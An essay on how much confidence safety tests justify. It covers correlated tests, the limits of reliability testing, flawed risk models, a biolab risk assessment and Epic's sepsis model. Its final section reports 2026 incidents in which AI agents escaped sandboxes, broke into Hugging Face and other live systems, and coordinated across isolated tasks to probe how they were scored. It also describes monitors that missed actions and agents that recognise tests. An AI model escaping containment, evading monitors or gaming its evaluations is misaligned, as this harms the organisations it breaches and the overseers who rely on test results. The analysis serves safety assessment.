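Statisticians measure how similar the results of repeated runs of a scenario are with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if every run of a scenario has the same result. To find the equivalent number of independent tests, they divide the total number of tests by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario. If 100 tests consist of ten runs of each of ten scenarios, and ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3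 = 3.7, so the tests are equivalent to about 27 independent ones. Even if 27 independent tests all succeeded, they would show with 95% confidence only that the success rate is at least 89.5%.

Repeating the same scenarios more times adds little evidence. If the operator ran each of the ten scenarios a thousand times, its 10,000 tests would be equivalent to about 33 independent ones. Running a hundred different scenarios once each would be equivalent to up to 100.

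The value of 0.3 for ρ is an assumption that the tests cannot verify, because one failure is almost no evidence about whether failures cluster. If ρ were 0.1, the 100 tests would be equivalent to about 53 independent ones, and if it were 1, to 10. The operator has to justify its choice of ρ by explaining what the runs had in common. An approving body that sees only "99 out of 100" cannot tell that the runs covered ten scenarios.

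When software tests may be correlated, a run with no failures can justify less confidence than a run with a few. Salako and Zhao (2022) showed this in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, which examines what an assessor can conservatively conclude from such tests, with examples from nuclear plants and autonomous vehicles. An unbroken run of successes could mean that every test merely repeated the first result, a possibility that mixed results rule out. They also found that an assessor who starts with too little confidence in the system gains nothing from such testing, because even favourable results eventually reduce that confidence.

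### The limits of testing

The number of failure-free tests needed grows in proportion to the reliability that the applicant wants to show, and it becomes impractical for the most demanding systems. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli considered a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, on average before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years to see a failure. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing the same failure probability for each run of a program, instead of each mission, would take about three billion runs without a failure.

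Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different method, Bayesian statistics, which updates an observer's prior belief with evidence. If an observer with no prior belief sees a system run for 1,000 hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another 1,000 is only 50%. For a 50% chance of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to see the system run for a billion hours without failing.

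Developers can try to get round this by fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement, but progress tends to slow because the faults that cause frequent failures usually show up early and the rest take longer and longer to find. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average time to failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total test time rose almost twelvefold. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the record of another program and found that 23 faults would have to be removed before it met their target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

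An operator can also achieve a high containment rate by combining several less reliable barriers. If the hypothetical operator built a second barrier around the first, and each contained 99% of the releases that reached it, the two together would contain 99.99%, provided they failed independently. But if a power cut caused every failure of both barriers, they would fail together, and the second would add nothing. Testing each barrier separately would not reveal this. To confirm 99.99% directly, the operator would have to test the pair almost 30,000 times without a failure.

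Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Programmers wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict. Even an experiment that supported independence could not justify the assumption for very reliable systems, because joint failures could be too rare to appear in the test and still exceed the target failure rate.

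The argument has less force for the hypothetical barrier, because the operator can run tests much faster than accidents will occur. At ten tests a day, 2,995 tests would take about 300 days and equal 60 years of accidents at 50 a year. Butler and Finelli recognise this exception for slow systems, but the flight-control software they had in mind processes about ten inputs a second and does not qualify. The operator could therefore demonstrate 99.9% by testing if it were willing to pay for the tests. Demonstrating 99.9999% would still be impractical, because it would take about three million tests without a failure, or more than 800 years at the same pace.

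### What other evidence can add

Littlewood and Strigini considered other grounds for confidence, such as a good record with similar products. Such a record helps, but less than one might expect. If a company has built ten barriers and all of them met their targets, an observer who began with no view about the company should give the next one an 11 in 12 chance, or about 92%, of meeting its target. This also assumes that the new barrier resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

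Mathematical proof can establish that a design has a certain property, such as never opening two doors at once. But a proof can contain mistakes, and it applies to a description of the system, which may leave something out. Analyzing the parts also depends on knowing how they interact. Combining a good record with a long clean test justifies more confidence than either alone, but Littlewood and Strigini expected the gain to be modest. In their example, an observer who needs an average life of a million hours but can test for only a thousand must more or less believe in the million hours before testing begins.

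*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about autonomous vehicles. Other evidence can make up for a shortage of testing only if it supports very strong beliefs before testing begins, and how to justify them is still an open question. For less extreme targets, the same Bayesian methods can provide enough confidence.

An engineer can test a physical barrier, such as a wall, at twice the pressure it will ever face, and a pass gives good reason to expect it to hold at normal pressure. Software usually can't be tested with such a margin, because it can fail on a particular combination of inputs that puts no obvious stress on it. If the hypothetical operator's AI model also runs the ventilation, an overpressure test of the walls would provide little evidence about whether the model will switch on the right fan.

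A harder test can also replace many ordinary ones. In an illustration by Kaur, an unsafe system fails a demanding test 90% of the time and a safe one fails it 10% of the time, so a safe system is nine times as likely to pass. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence when the harm rates being compared are 0.1% and 0.05%. However, the 90% and 10% failure rates are difficult to know, and if safe systems failed the test as often as unsafe ones, a pass would provide no evidence of safety.

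*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations. All five combine probability estimates with deterministic guarantees that certain unacceptable events cannot happen in defined conditions. Such guarantees are hard to give for today's advanced AI models, whose inner workings developers do not fully understand.

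Computers have become much faster since 1993, so developers can now run far more simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and accepted that this had eased the shortage of tests. The main doubt is then whether the simulated set-up is right and detects failures. The limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence available and the money for testing, and they denied having set a fixed number for it.

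An approving body can also avoid relying on a level of reliability that nobody can demonstrate. The British nuclear guidelines that Littlewood and Strigini cited in 1993 did not allow a safety assessment to assume that critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, however good its developers believed it to be. A plant that needed more protection had to get it from separate safety mechanisms. The hypothetical operator could similarly claim only the 95.3% success rate that its tests support, and limit the amount of material in the process so that escapes at the corresponding rate would not seriously harm anyone.

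## Why can a model's projection not confirm itself?

The hypothetical operator might answer doubts about its 100 physical tests by pointing to its 100,000 simulated releases, which have very little sampling error. If the barrier held in 99,000 of those runs, the 95% confidence interval for the simulated success rate would be about 98.94% to 99.06%. Ten million runs with the same success rate would narrow it to about 98.994% to 99.006%.

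But this interval only measures how close the operator's result is to the answer the model would give after endless runs, not how close that answer is to the truth. Suppose the model assumes that staff always close the inner door before opening a vessel, and it projects that 99% of accidental releases will be contained. If the door is actually open during 2% of accidental releases, and the material then always escapes, the true containment rate is 98% of 99%, or about 97%. More runs would only bring the result closer to 99%.

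The operator could rerun the simulation with the door open and watch the rate fall. To do that, someone has to suspect the door.

### Allowing for a flawed model

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated risk is the probability of an accident on the condition that the calculation and everything behind it are sound. To get the probability of the accident itself, we also have to consider what happens if they are not:

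P(failure) = P(failure | model sound) × P(model sound) + P(failure | model flawed) × P(model flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose the operator's physical tests all used small releases, so the model is the only evidence about large ones. The model projects that 1% of large releases will escape. The approving body thinks there is a 90% chance that the model is sound for large releases, and expects 20% of them to escape if it is flawed. The formula gives 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.029, or 2.9%. More than two-thirds of that risk comes from the possibility that the model is flawed.

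The example has to concern large releases because the tests would have exposed such a serious flaw if it affected small ones. At a failure rate of 20%, the operator should have seen about 20 escapes in 100 tests, but it saw only one.

The 2.9% is an average over two possibilities. With ten large releases a year, the plant will have about one escape per decade if the model is sound and two a year if it is flawed. If the model is flawed, the approving body will probably learn of the mistake from an escape within a year.

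The correction matters most when the calculated risk is very small. Ord and colleagues imagine a report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the probability rises to just over one in a million. The same doubts would hardly change the operator's 1%, which triples only because the approving body doubts the model much more.

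*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies this reasoning to the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, might create a dangerous black hole. A physicist had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, but the chance that such an estimate is wrong is far greater than that.

An argument can allow for errors in some of its parts, for example by reaching the same conclusion in two ways. But Ord and colleagues note that it cannot fully allow for its own failure, because that would require a second argument about the first. The operator could have its model output a probability that the model is flawed, but the same mistaken assumption about the door could affect that number too.

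They also identify three ways an argument can fail: its theory may be inadequate, its model may apply the theory badly, or its calculations may contain mistakes. For the barrier, the theory covers how air carries particles, the model describes this building's rooms and seals, and the calculations turn the model into a percentage. If the probability of being right is 98% for the theory, 93% for the model given the theory, and 99% for the calculations, the probability that all three are right is the product of these, about 90%. Proving that the calculations contain no mistakes would raise it only to about 91%.

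Calculation errors still cause disasters, and they can stay hidden for years. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. A widely used search routine in the Java programming language had a bug for nine years before anyone found it.

### Is the chance of a flaw just a guess?

An operator could fairly object that the approving body made up the 10% and 20% figures. The table shows how much the answer depends on them when the model projects a 1% failure rate.

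| Chance that the model is flawed | 5% of releases escape if it is | 20% escape | 50% escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 1.4% | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| 30% | 2.2% | 6.7% | 15.7% |

The results range from practically no change to a risk almost 16 times as high, so the formula cannot settle a dispute about the model. But accepting the unadjusted 1% also means guessing that the chance of a flaw is zero.

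Ord and colleagues accept that accurate values for the chance of a flaw are unlikely to be available, so they look for evidence that gives a rough idea. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Serious flaws must be more common than that, because many never lead to a retraction. In hospitals, where mistakes can kill, about 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve a dose error. These figures suggest that a one in a thousand chance of a flaw would be optimistic for a complicated model, but they do not measure how often containment models are wrong. A record of how similar models performed when outsiders later tested them would be better evidence.

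*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers a similar objection in the debate about catastrophic risks from AI. It argues that risk managers routinely have to use imprecise and contested probabilities from experts, and that they have no alternative when they must choose and doing nothing is one of the options. This defence is weaker for the hypothetical plant, because the approving body can postpone its decision and ask for physical tests with large releases.

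It can also use the formula without estimating the chance of a flaw. Suppose it will accept a failure rate of at most 2% and still expects 20% of large releases to escape if the model is flawed. The chance of a flaw can then be at most about 5%. The operator has to supply evidence that justifies this much confidence, and discussing that evidence is more useful than debating whether the true chance is 8% or 12%.

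Another objection is that a flawed model might just as well overstate the risk. Ord and colleagues agree that this is possible in general, but a very low estimate leaves little room for the true risk to be lower. If the operator's model has a 10% chance of being flawed, and the barrier would then never fail, the failure rate falls only from 1% to 0.9%.

A second argument for the same conclusion reduces the chance that the conclusion rests only on flawed arguments. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 1%. Physical tests with large releases could provide an independent second argument, but another model trained on the same data probably could not.

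### Outside the training data

A model that learned from data can also be accurate under the conditions its data covers and wrong under others. Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a model was built and tested on and those in which it is used. This shift is hard to notice from the output alone, because the model's confidence estimate can stay high, or even rise, where there is little training data.

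Logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, shows how this happens. Suppose the operator trained such a model on releases that occurred while fans replaced the room's air four to eight times an hour. Containment improved with fan speed, so the trained model calculates a score of 1 + 0.5 × air changes per hour and converts it into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^(−score)). It predicts a 98.2% chance of containment at six air changes, 99.3% at eight, and 99.998% at twenty. In a real room, fans at that highest speed might stir up powder that had settled on the floor and blow it past the door seal. The training data include no releases at that speed, so the model could not account for this effect, yet it gives twenty air changes the highest probability of the three.

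Decision trees fail differently. They sort the training examples into groups and give each new case the prediction for its group. If the largest release in the training data was 50 grams, a tree cannot distinguish a 500-gram release from a 50-gram one, and will give both the same prediction if they are otherwise alike.

The operator could add a warning for inputs outside the range of the training data. It would flag the 500-gram release, but not a change in something the model does not take as input, such as the supplier of door seals.

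A good record of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, would not confirm the projection either. If the model predicted a 99% chance of containment for each of a thousand small releases, and the barrier contained about 990 of them, the model was well calibrated for small releases, but its predictions for large ones could still be badly wrong. Holding back some of the data for testing does not help if those data also contain only small releases. AI agents pose an added difficulty because some behave differently when they recognise a test.

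### A laboratory with a 70% or a 0.11% risk

Outside reviewers twice examined a containment projection for the National Bio and Agro-Defense Facility, a laboratory that the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) planned to build in Manhattan, Kansas. For the non-AI model behind the projection, analysts listed the ways a pathogen could escape and estimated the probability of each, so reviewers could question the assumptions one by one.

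The laboratory would study diseases such as foot-and-mouth, a highly contagious viral infection of cattle, pigs and other cloven-hoofed animals. After a federal watchdog raised concerns about DHS's analysis of how the virus might spread, Congress ordered a risk assessment for the site and asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review it. Congress withheld construction money until the review was complete.

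In 2010 the National Research Council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* found "several major shortcomings" in DHS's work. It also reported a nearly 70% chance that a release of the virus would cause an infection outside the laboratory during its 50-year life. The council calculated this from DHS's own numbers, according to the Lawrence Journal-World (2010). Ronald Atlas, who chaired the review, gave KCUR (2010) the same figure.

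The 70% figure came from the two most dangerous scenarios, which involved contaminated objects and workers without respiratory protection. The council did not endorse the figure as the true risk, because it thought DHS's methods and assumptions might have understated it. The council's *Evaluation of a Site-Specific Risk Assessment* praised DHS's model of how the wind would carry the virus as state of the art, but airborne spread turned out to matter less than the exposure of cattle near the site.

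Congress told DHS to revise the assessment and the council to review it again. The update, published in 2012, covered 142 events that could lead to an accidental release, including earthquakes and tornadoes. It put their combined probability at about 0.11% over 50 years, or 1 in 46,000 per year. If the risk is the same every year, the earlier estimate of 70% is equivalent to about 2.4% per year, or 1 in 42. The estimated annual risk therefore fell by a factor of about 1,100 in two years.

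The 70% is the chance of an infection that causes an outbreak, while the 0.11% is the chance of any accidental release. Since a release need not infect anything, comparing the chance of the same event would show an even larger fall. KMAN's *NBAF assessment* (2012), an Associated Press story on a local radio station's website, wrongly described both figures as the chance of a release, and its headline gave the new figure as .01%, about a tenth of the real one.

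According to that story, the updated assessment attributed the lower risk to changes in the laboratory's design, the plans for which were now 65% complete. The National Research Council's *Evaluation of the Updated Site-Specific Risk Assessment* (2012) found the design sound and agreed that the improvements might explain part of the fall. But the assessment did not clearly reflect the new plans. The council's main example of a design change was a structure strengthened against tornadoes, and DHS had left this out of its tornado calculation, so the strengthening did not lower the figure.

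The council found that questionable assumptions had made the estimates artificially low. In at least one scenario, DHS had assumed, with little justification, that the laboratory's workers would make several times fewer errors than similarly skilled workers in similar facilities. It had underestimated how much infectious material could escape, and had sometimes chosen the lowest available input when other data pointed to a higher risk. It had also treated all events as independent.

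Such choices matter because a risk assessment multiplies many numbers together, so three inputs that are each ten times too low make the result a thousand times too low. The council did not calculate how much each assumption contributed to the fall, so nobody can say how much of it came from better plans and how much from optimistic inputs.

By contrast, the council thought DHS had overstated the danger from earthquakes and tornadoes. DHS had concluded that they were about 20 times as likely to cause a release as the laboratory's operations. The earthquake calculation used a type of shaking that mainly affects taller buildings, which made a damaging earthquake look perhaps 20 times too likely. The tornado calculation implied that any wind above a certain speed would release all the available material.

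These overestimates hid how far the estimated risk from human error had fallen. In the 2010 assessment, two operational scenarios were enough to produce the 70%. If natural hazards made up about 20/21 of the later 0.11%, everyday operations accounted for only about 0.005% over 50 years.

Chapter 9 of the National Research Council's 2012 review adds that, outside its epidemic model, DHS measured only the uncertainty from random variation ("stochastic variability"). The hypothetical operator also measures only random variation when it reports the interval around its 100,000 runs. DHS had not fully examined how the result would change under other assumptions, and the council warned of "a false sense of precision". The council also said the assessment might have missed some risks altogether.

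The council concluded that the update was an insufficient basis for judging the risks, but gave no estimate of its own. Few comparable laboratories existed, so there was little experience to check an estimate against, and in many cases the council could not verify DHS's results from the methods and data in the report. The true risk could have been well above 0.11% and still far below 70%.

The formula shows how little anyone could rely on the 0.11% figure. Someone who was 99% sure of the updated assessment and gave a 1% chance to the earlier 70% would estimate the risk at about 0.8%, seven times DHS's figure.

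### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. In 2018, Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model to predict it. Epic had developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model, which used logistic regression to give each patient a new risk score every 15 minutes.

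Epic reported that the model had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. A perfect model has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of the model, a test on data that the developer had not used. The data covered 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital in 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model's AUROC was 0.63. At the alert threshold they used, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. It produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalisations, and only 12% of those alerts were for patients with sepsis. It identified just 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors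 had not treated promptly.

Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributed the difference in results to the definition of sepsis and did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis. Epic had identified cases from billing records and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal health agencies use, and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened.

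Epic's definition made the task easier. Once a doctor suspects sepsis and orders tests, the order is a clue. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that researchers in a later study suspected the model was picking up such clues. A model that detects a doctor's suspicion can score well on past records and still give the doctor no new information. Testing Epic's model on more records with the same definition would have confirmed the high score, just as more simulated releases with the door closed would confirm the 99%.

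Distribution shift also played a part. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several conditions at once. Its AUROC ranged from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72.

### When outsiders confirmed the developer's figures

Outside testing has sometimes supported Epic's claims. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined the results of 22 external studies. For Epic's Deterioration Index, which predicts whether a patient will need intensive care or die, the average result in outside studies almost matched Epic's own. The original sepsis model and the models for readmission and end-of-life care performed worse than Epic had reported.

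Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. It uses a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can fine-tune it for their own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had fine-tuned it, and found that it beat the original at every site.

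| Epic model | AUROC reported by Epic | AUROC in external tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration Index | 0.80 | 0.79 (Patel and colleagues) |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 (Patel and colleagues) |
| End-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 (Patel and colleagues) |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 (Patel and colleagues) |
| Sepsis, version 2 | 0.83–0.86 | 0.82–0.92 (Wong and colleagues) |

Epic's models are a small sample from one company, but a record like theirs could help estimate the chance of a flaw. A developer's figure deserves some weight, but without the external tests a hospital could not have known which of Epic's models would hold up.

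Even a confirmed average may not hold at a particular hospital. The Deterioration Index had an AUROC of 0.63 in one study and 0.85 at a hospital in another. In the study by Wong and colleagues, one health system had to set the new sepsis model's alert threshold at 14 to catch 60% of sepsis cases, while another had to set it at 37. Between 74% and 87% of the patients who triggered alerts at these thresholds did not have sepsis. The study also left out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against relying on the model's scores at that point. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases at one site.

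The sites were already using the new model during the study, so its alerts may have prompted doctors to order the tests and antibiotics that the study used to identify sepsis. That could have made the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues thought a large effect was unlikely, because the sites had used the older model's alerts before and the recorded rate of sepsis did not change.

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, avoided this problem by testing the new model while it ran silently at three hospitals near Boston. Their preprint covers 31,951 hospitalisations and a version of the model without fine-tuning. They first used the common method of judging the model by one score per hospitalisation. They took the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients who developed sepsis,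 and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86, at the top of Epic's range.

But staff on a ward see a stream of scores and do not know when sepsis will begin. Tuttle and colleagues therefore checked the model every hour by comparing its recent scores with what happened over the next eight hours. The AUROC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with six under the first method. Many hospitals mute alerts for a period after each one to spare their staff, so an early false alarm could silence a later correct alert. When the researchers simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.53.

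The low hourly result may not apply to hospitals that fine-tune the model. Wong and colleagues also judged individual scores and found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour window. Another 2026 study that Tuttle and colleagues cite found an AUROC of 0.84 for a fine-tuned version over eight hours. Nobody has compared the two versions on the same patients, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference.

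The 0.86 and the 0.62 describe the same software and the same patients. A hospital that saw only the 0.86 would have a figure that outsiders had confirmed but still would not know how often the alerts were correct.

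## What have containment failures at AI developers shown about their safety evidence?

When the hazard is an AI agent, the barrier is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent can reach. The developer usually owns the sandbox, tests it and decides whether to go ahead. Unlike a powder, an agent can look for a gap and keep trying. In 2026, agents at several developers escaped their sandboxes, so outsiders could compare what the developers had believed about containment with what happened.

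### What developers relied on

To measure how well a model can hack, developers switch off some of the safeguards that make it refuse, because refusals would hide what it can do. The decision to run such a test is a safety approval, and it depends on the claim that the sandbox will contain the model with those safeguards off.

Few formal rules covered that decision. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, applied to models the company had released to outside users, but only in some cases to models used in-house. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had warned in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) that testing before release does nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or in-house use. It wanted strong security long before release, as for dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology.

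OpenAI did monitor some of this work. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, it had focused its monitoring on in-house use and on its main reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trying tasks and receiving rewards. It considered these the highest-risk activities, and did not monitor all of the other runs in which a model could use tools.

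Months before the July break-in, two employees told OpenAI executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times story in DT Next, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company takes security concerns seriously.

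### A model that kept trying

OpenAI described an early failure on 20 July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). It had built a model to work alone for long periods and let some employees use it. In one task, the model had instructions to post its results only in the company's internal chat, but the instructions that came with the task directed it to post them on a public website. The model spent about an hour finding a way around the sandbox, where earlier models had given up, and posted the results on the website.

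The earlier models' good record had made the sandbox look stronger than it was, because none of them had kept trying long enough to test it properly. A containment success rate therefore applies only to the sandbox and model that were tested together, and it must be measured again for a more persistent model.

OpenAI acknowledged that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed these failures, and that no fixed set of tests can cover every behaviour. It paused access to the model, wrote new evaluations based on the incidents, and added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions instead of judging each one separately. It then replayed a small set of the tasks that had gone wrong. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access to the model.

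OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks, the share of actions caught, or the result that would have kept the model offline. It had also built the safeguards in response to these incidents, so the replay used what FDA calls development data. Such a test can show that a repair works, but not how the safeguards will handle a new kind of failure.

The severity ratings are questionable too. In one of the missed actions, the model tried without a good reason to access computers assigned to other employees, but failed. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Both actions would be minor if rated by the damage done, although they could have been serious if they had succeeded.

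OpenAI also reported several weeks of renewed use without a serious circumvention. This is better evidence than the replay because OpenAI did not choose the tasks to match known failures. But it depends on the new monitor, since a circumvention that the monitor missed might never be recorded.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities. OpenAI explains in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that it had reduced the models' safeguards for the test. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to target it.

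The attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed it on 16 July. According to its August technical report, OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after the disclosure. Until then, OpenAI's records would have supported a claim that nothing had escaped from the test.

An early account, Mondaq's *Your AI Vendor's Test Just Broke Containment* (2026), described two models that broke out to steal the test's answer key. METR's investigation, published on 26 August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they had mainly been trying to understand how the test's scoring worked rather than steal the answers.

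This difference affects the remedy. Better protection of the answer key might prevent a repeat if the agents were only seeking the answers. But if agents will attack other systems to find out how they are scored, the problem could arise in any scored task. The agents also shared what they learned, so a developer would have been wrong to count 1,200 supposedly isolated agents as 1,200 independent tests.

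OpenAI found more cases of agents escaping containment as it widened its investigation, according to *OpenAI Flags Possible Critical Cybersecurity Risk in Upcoming Model, Tightens Controls*, a Reuters report in Asharq Al-Awsat. The New York Times later counted about a dozen incidents in which OpenAI's systems had breached or tried to breach organisations, or had otherwise misbehaved, without being instructed to.

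### Three breaches in 141,000 tests

Anthropic began searching its test records on 23 July and halted all cyber evaluations the same day. News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 tests and found three cases, dating back to April, in which Claude models had entered the live systems of real organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 gained access to a production database. Anthropic told the three organisations on 27 July, two of which had not known about the breach.

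The tests were misconfigured, so models that should have faced only simulated targets could reach real ones. In the most serious case, details of the test environment matched the fictional organisation in the model's instructions, so the model may have mistaken a real target for part of the exercise. A model that behaves well towards systems it knows are real could still make this mistake.

Three organisations were hacked in Anthropic's 141,000 tests, a rate of about 1 in 47,000. Describing this as a 99.998% containment success rate would be misleading, because most of the tests may never have given a model an opportunity to reach a real system. If only 300 tests had the faulty configuration, the success rate among those would be 99%.

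The record was also clean only because nobody had examined it. Anthropic had held the transcripts since April but found the breaches only after OpenAI's disclosure gave it a reason to look. Before 23 July, it could have truthfully said that it knew of no breaches, but this would have been almost worthless as evidence. Reuters reported that in September Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

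### OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases

OpenAI responded with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, which said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called the safety case an "aspirational north star" and doubted that one for an AI model could yet be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new and complex behaviour.

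The first of the documentation's three subjects would be alignment training, which aims to make the model behave as its developers intend. Developers would look for faulty training tasks that reward cheating, and would track whether the model recognises when it is being tested. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they would also set thresholds for this recognition that would block further progress if crossed.

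The second subject is containment. Developers would repeatedly attack their own sandboxes with partly trained versions of the model and close the gaps they found. They would also store records of agents' actions in a form that nobody can alter. The third subject is live monitoring. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time.

Another team member would then look for flaws in the case and assess the risk separately in a dissent report. The team behind the run would have to respond. According to *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on a Chinese financial news site, the case and the dissent would go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom could veto the run. Auditors would have enough access to check the case's claims. If a new vulnerability undermined the case, every run that depended on the case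 would be paused under a prepared plan.

The dissent report addresses the weakness that the Nimrod review found in military safety cases, because somebody now has the job of arguing that the run is unsafe. But that person and the people with vetoes all work for the same company and may have the same assumptions about how the sandbox works. OpenAI does say it will hold the leader in charge of a run responsible for the safety case and for any incident.

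The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but exclude in-house and public deployment. The Hugging Face attack happened during an evaluation, so a developer that applied the guidelines only to training could still have a similar incident. By 18 August, OpenAI had separately extended its monitoring to evaluations with tools. The guidelines list the kinds of evidence a case should contain, but the published accounts give no figure for how reliable a sandbox or monitor must be. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary on AI news, Zvi Mowshowitz was unsure the guidelines would be enough but thought full implementation would put the field "miles ahead" of current practice.

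### When AI agents test the sandbox

By November, OpenAI was training its frontier models without live internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes sandboxes inside virtual machines (simulated computers that separate a program from the real one) and an outer boundary that cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. Teams of the company's strongest models continuously try to escape, reach the internet or contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from.

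OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from 23 October, reports that in these attempts the agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated across tasks that were supposed to be separate. A demonstrated escape proves that a gap exists, whatever the motives or abilities of the model that found it, and engineers can try the escape again after the repair to see whether it still works.

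A finding of "no escape" would be much weaker evidence. If the agents make 10,000 independent attempts and none gets out, the rule of three puts the chance of an escape at no more than about 0.03% per attempt. A training run with a million tasks could still have up to 300 escapes. The true number should be lower, because the agents in the test are trying to get out and most agents in training are not.

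But the attempts are probably not independent. If they all come from copies of one model, every attempt will miss a gap that the model cannot recognise. 10,000 attempts by one model would be equivalent to about three independent ones if the intraclass correlation were 0.3, the value assumed earlier for repeated release scenarios. The correlation for AI agents could be higher or lower.

The model in training may also become more capable than the models that tested its sandbox. Developers can reduce this problem by retesting with partly trained versions of the new model, as OpenAI's guidelines recommend, but the last version tested is always older than the one that continues training. A new model can suddenly find what earlier ones missed, as the long-running model did.

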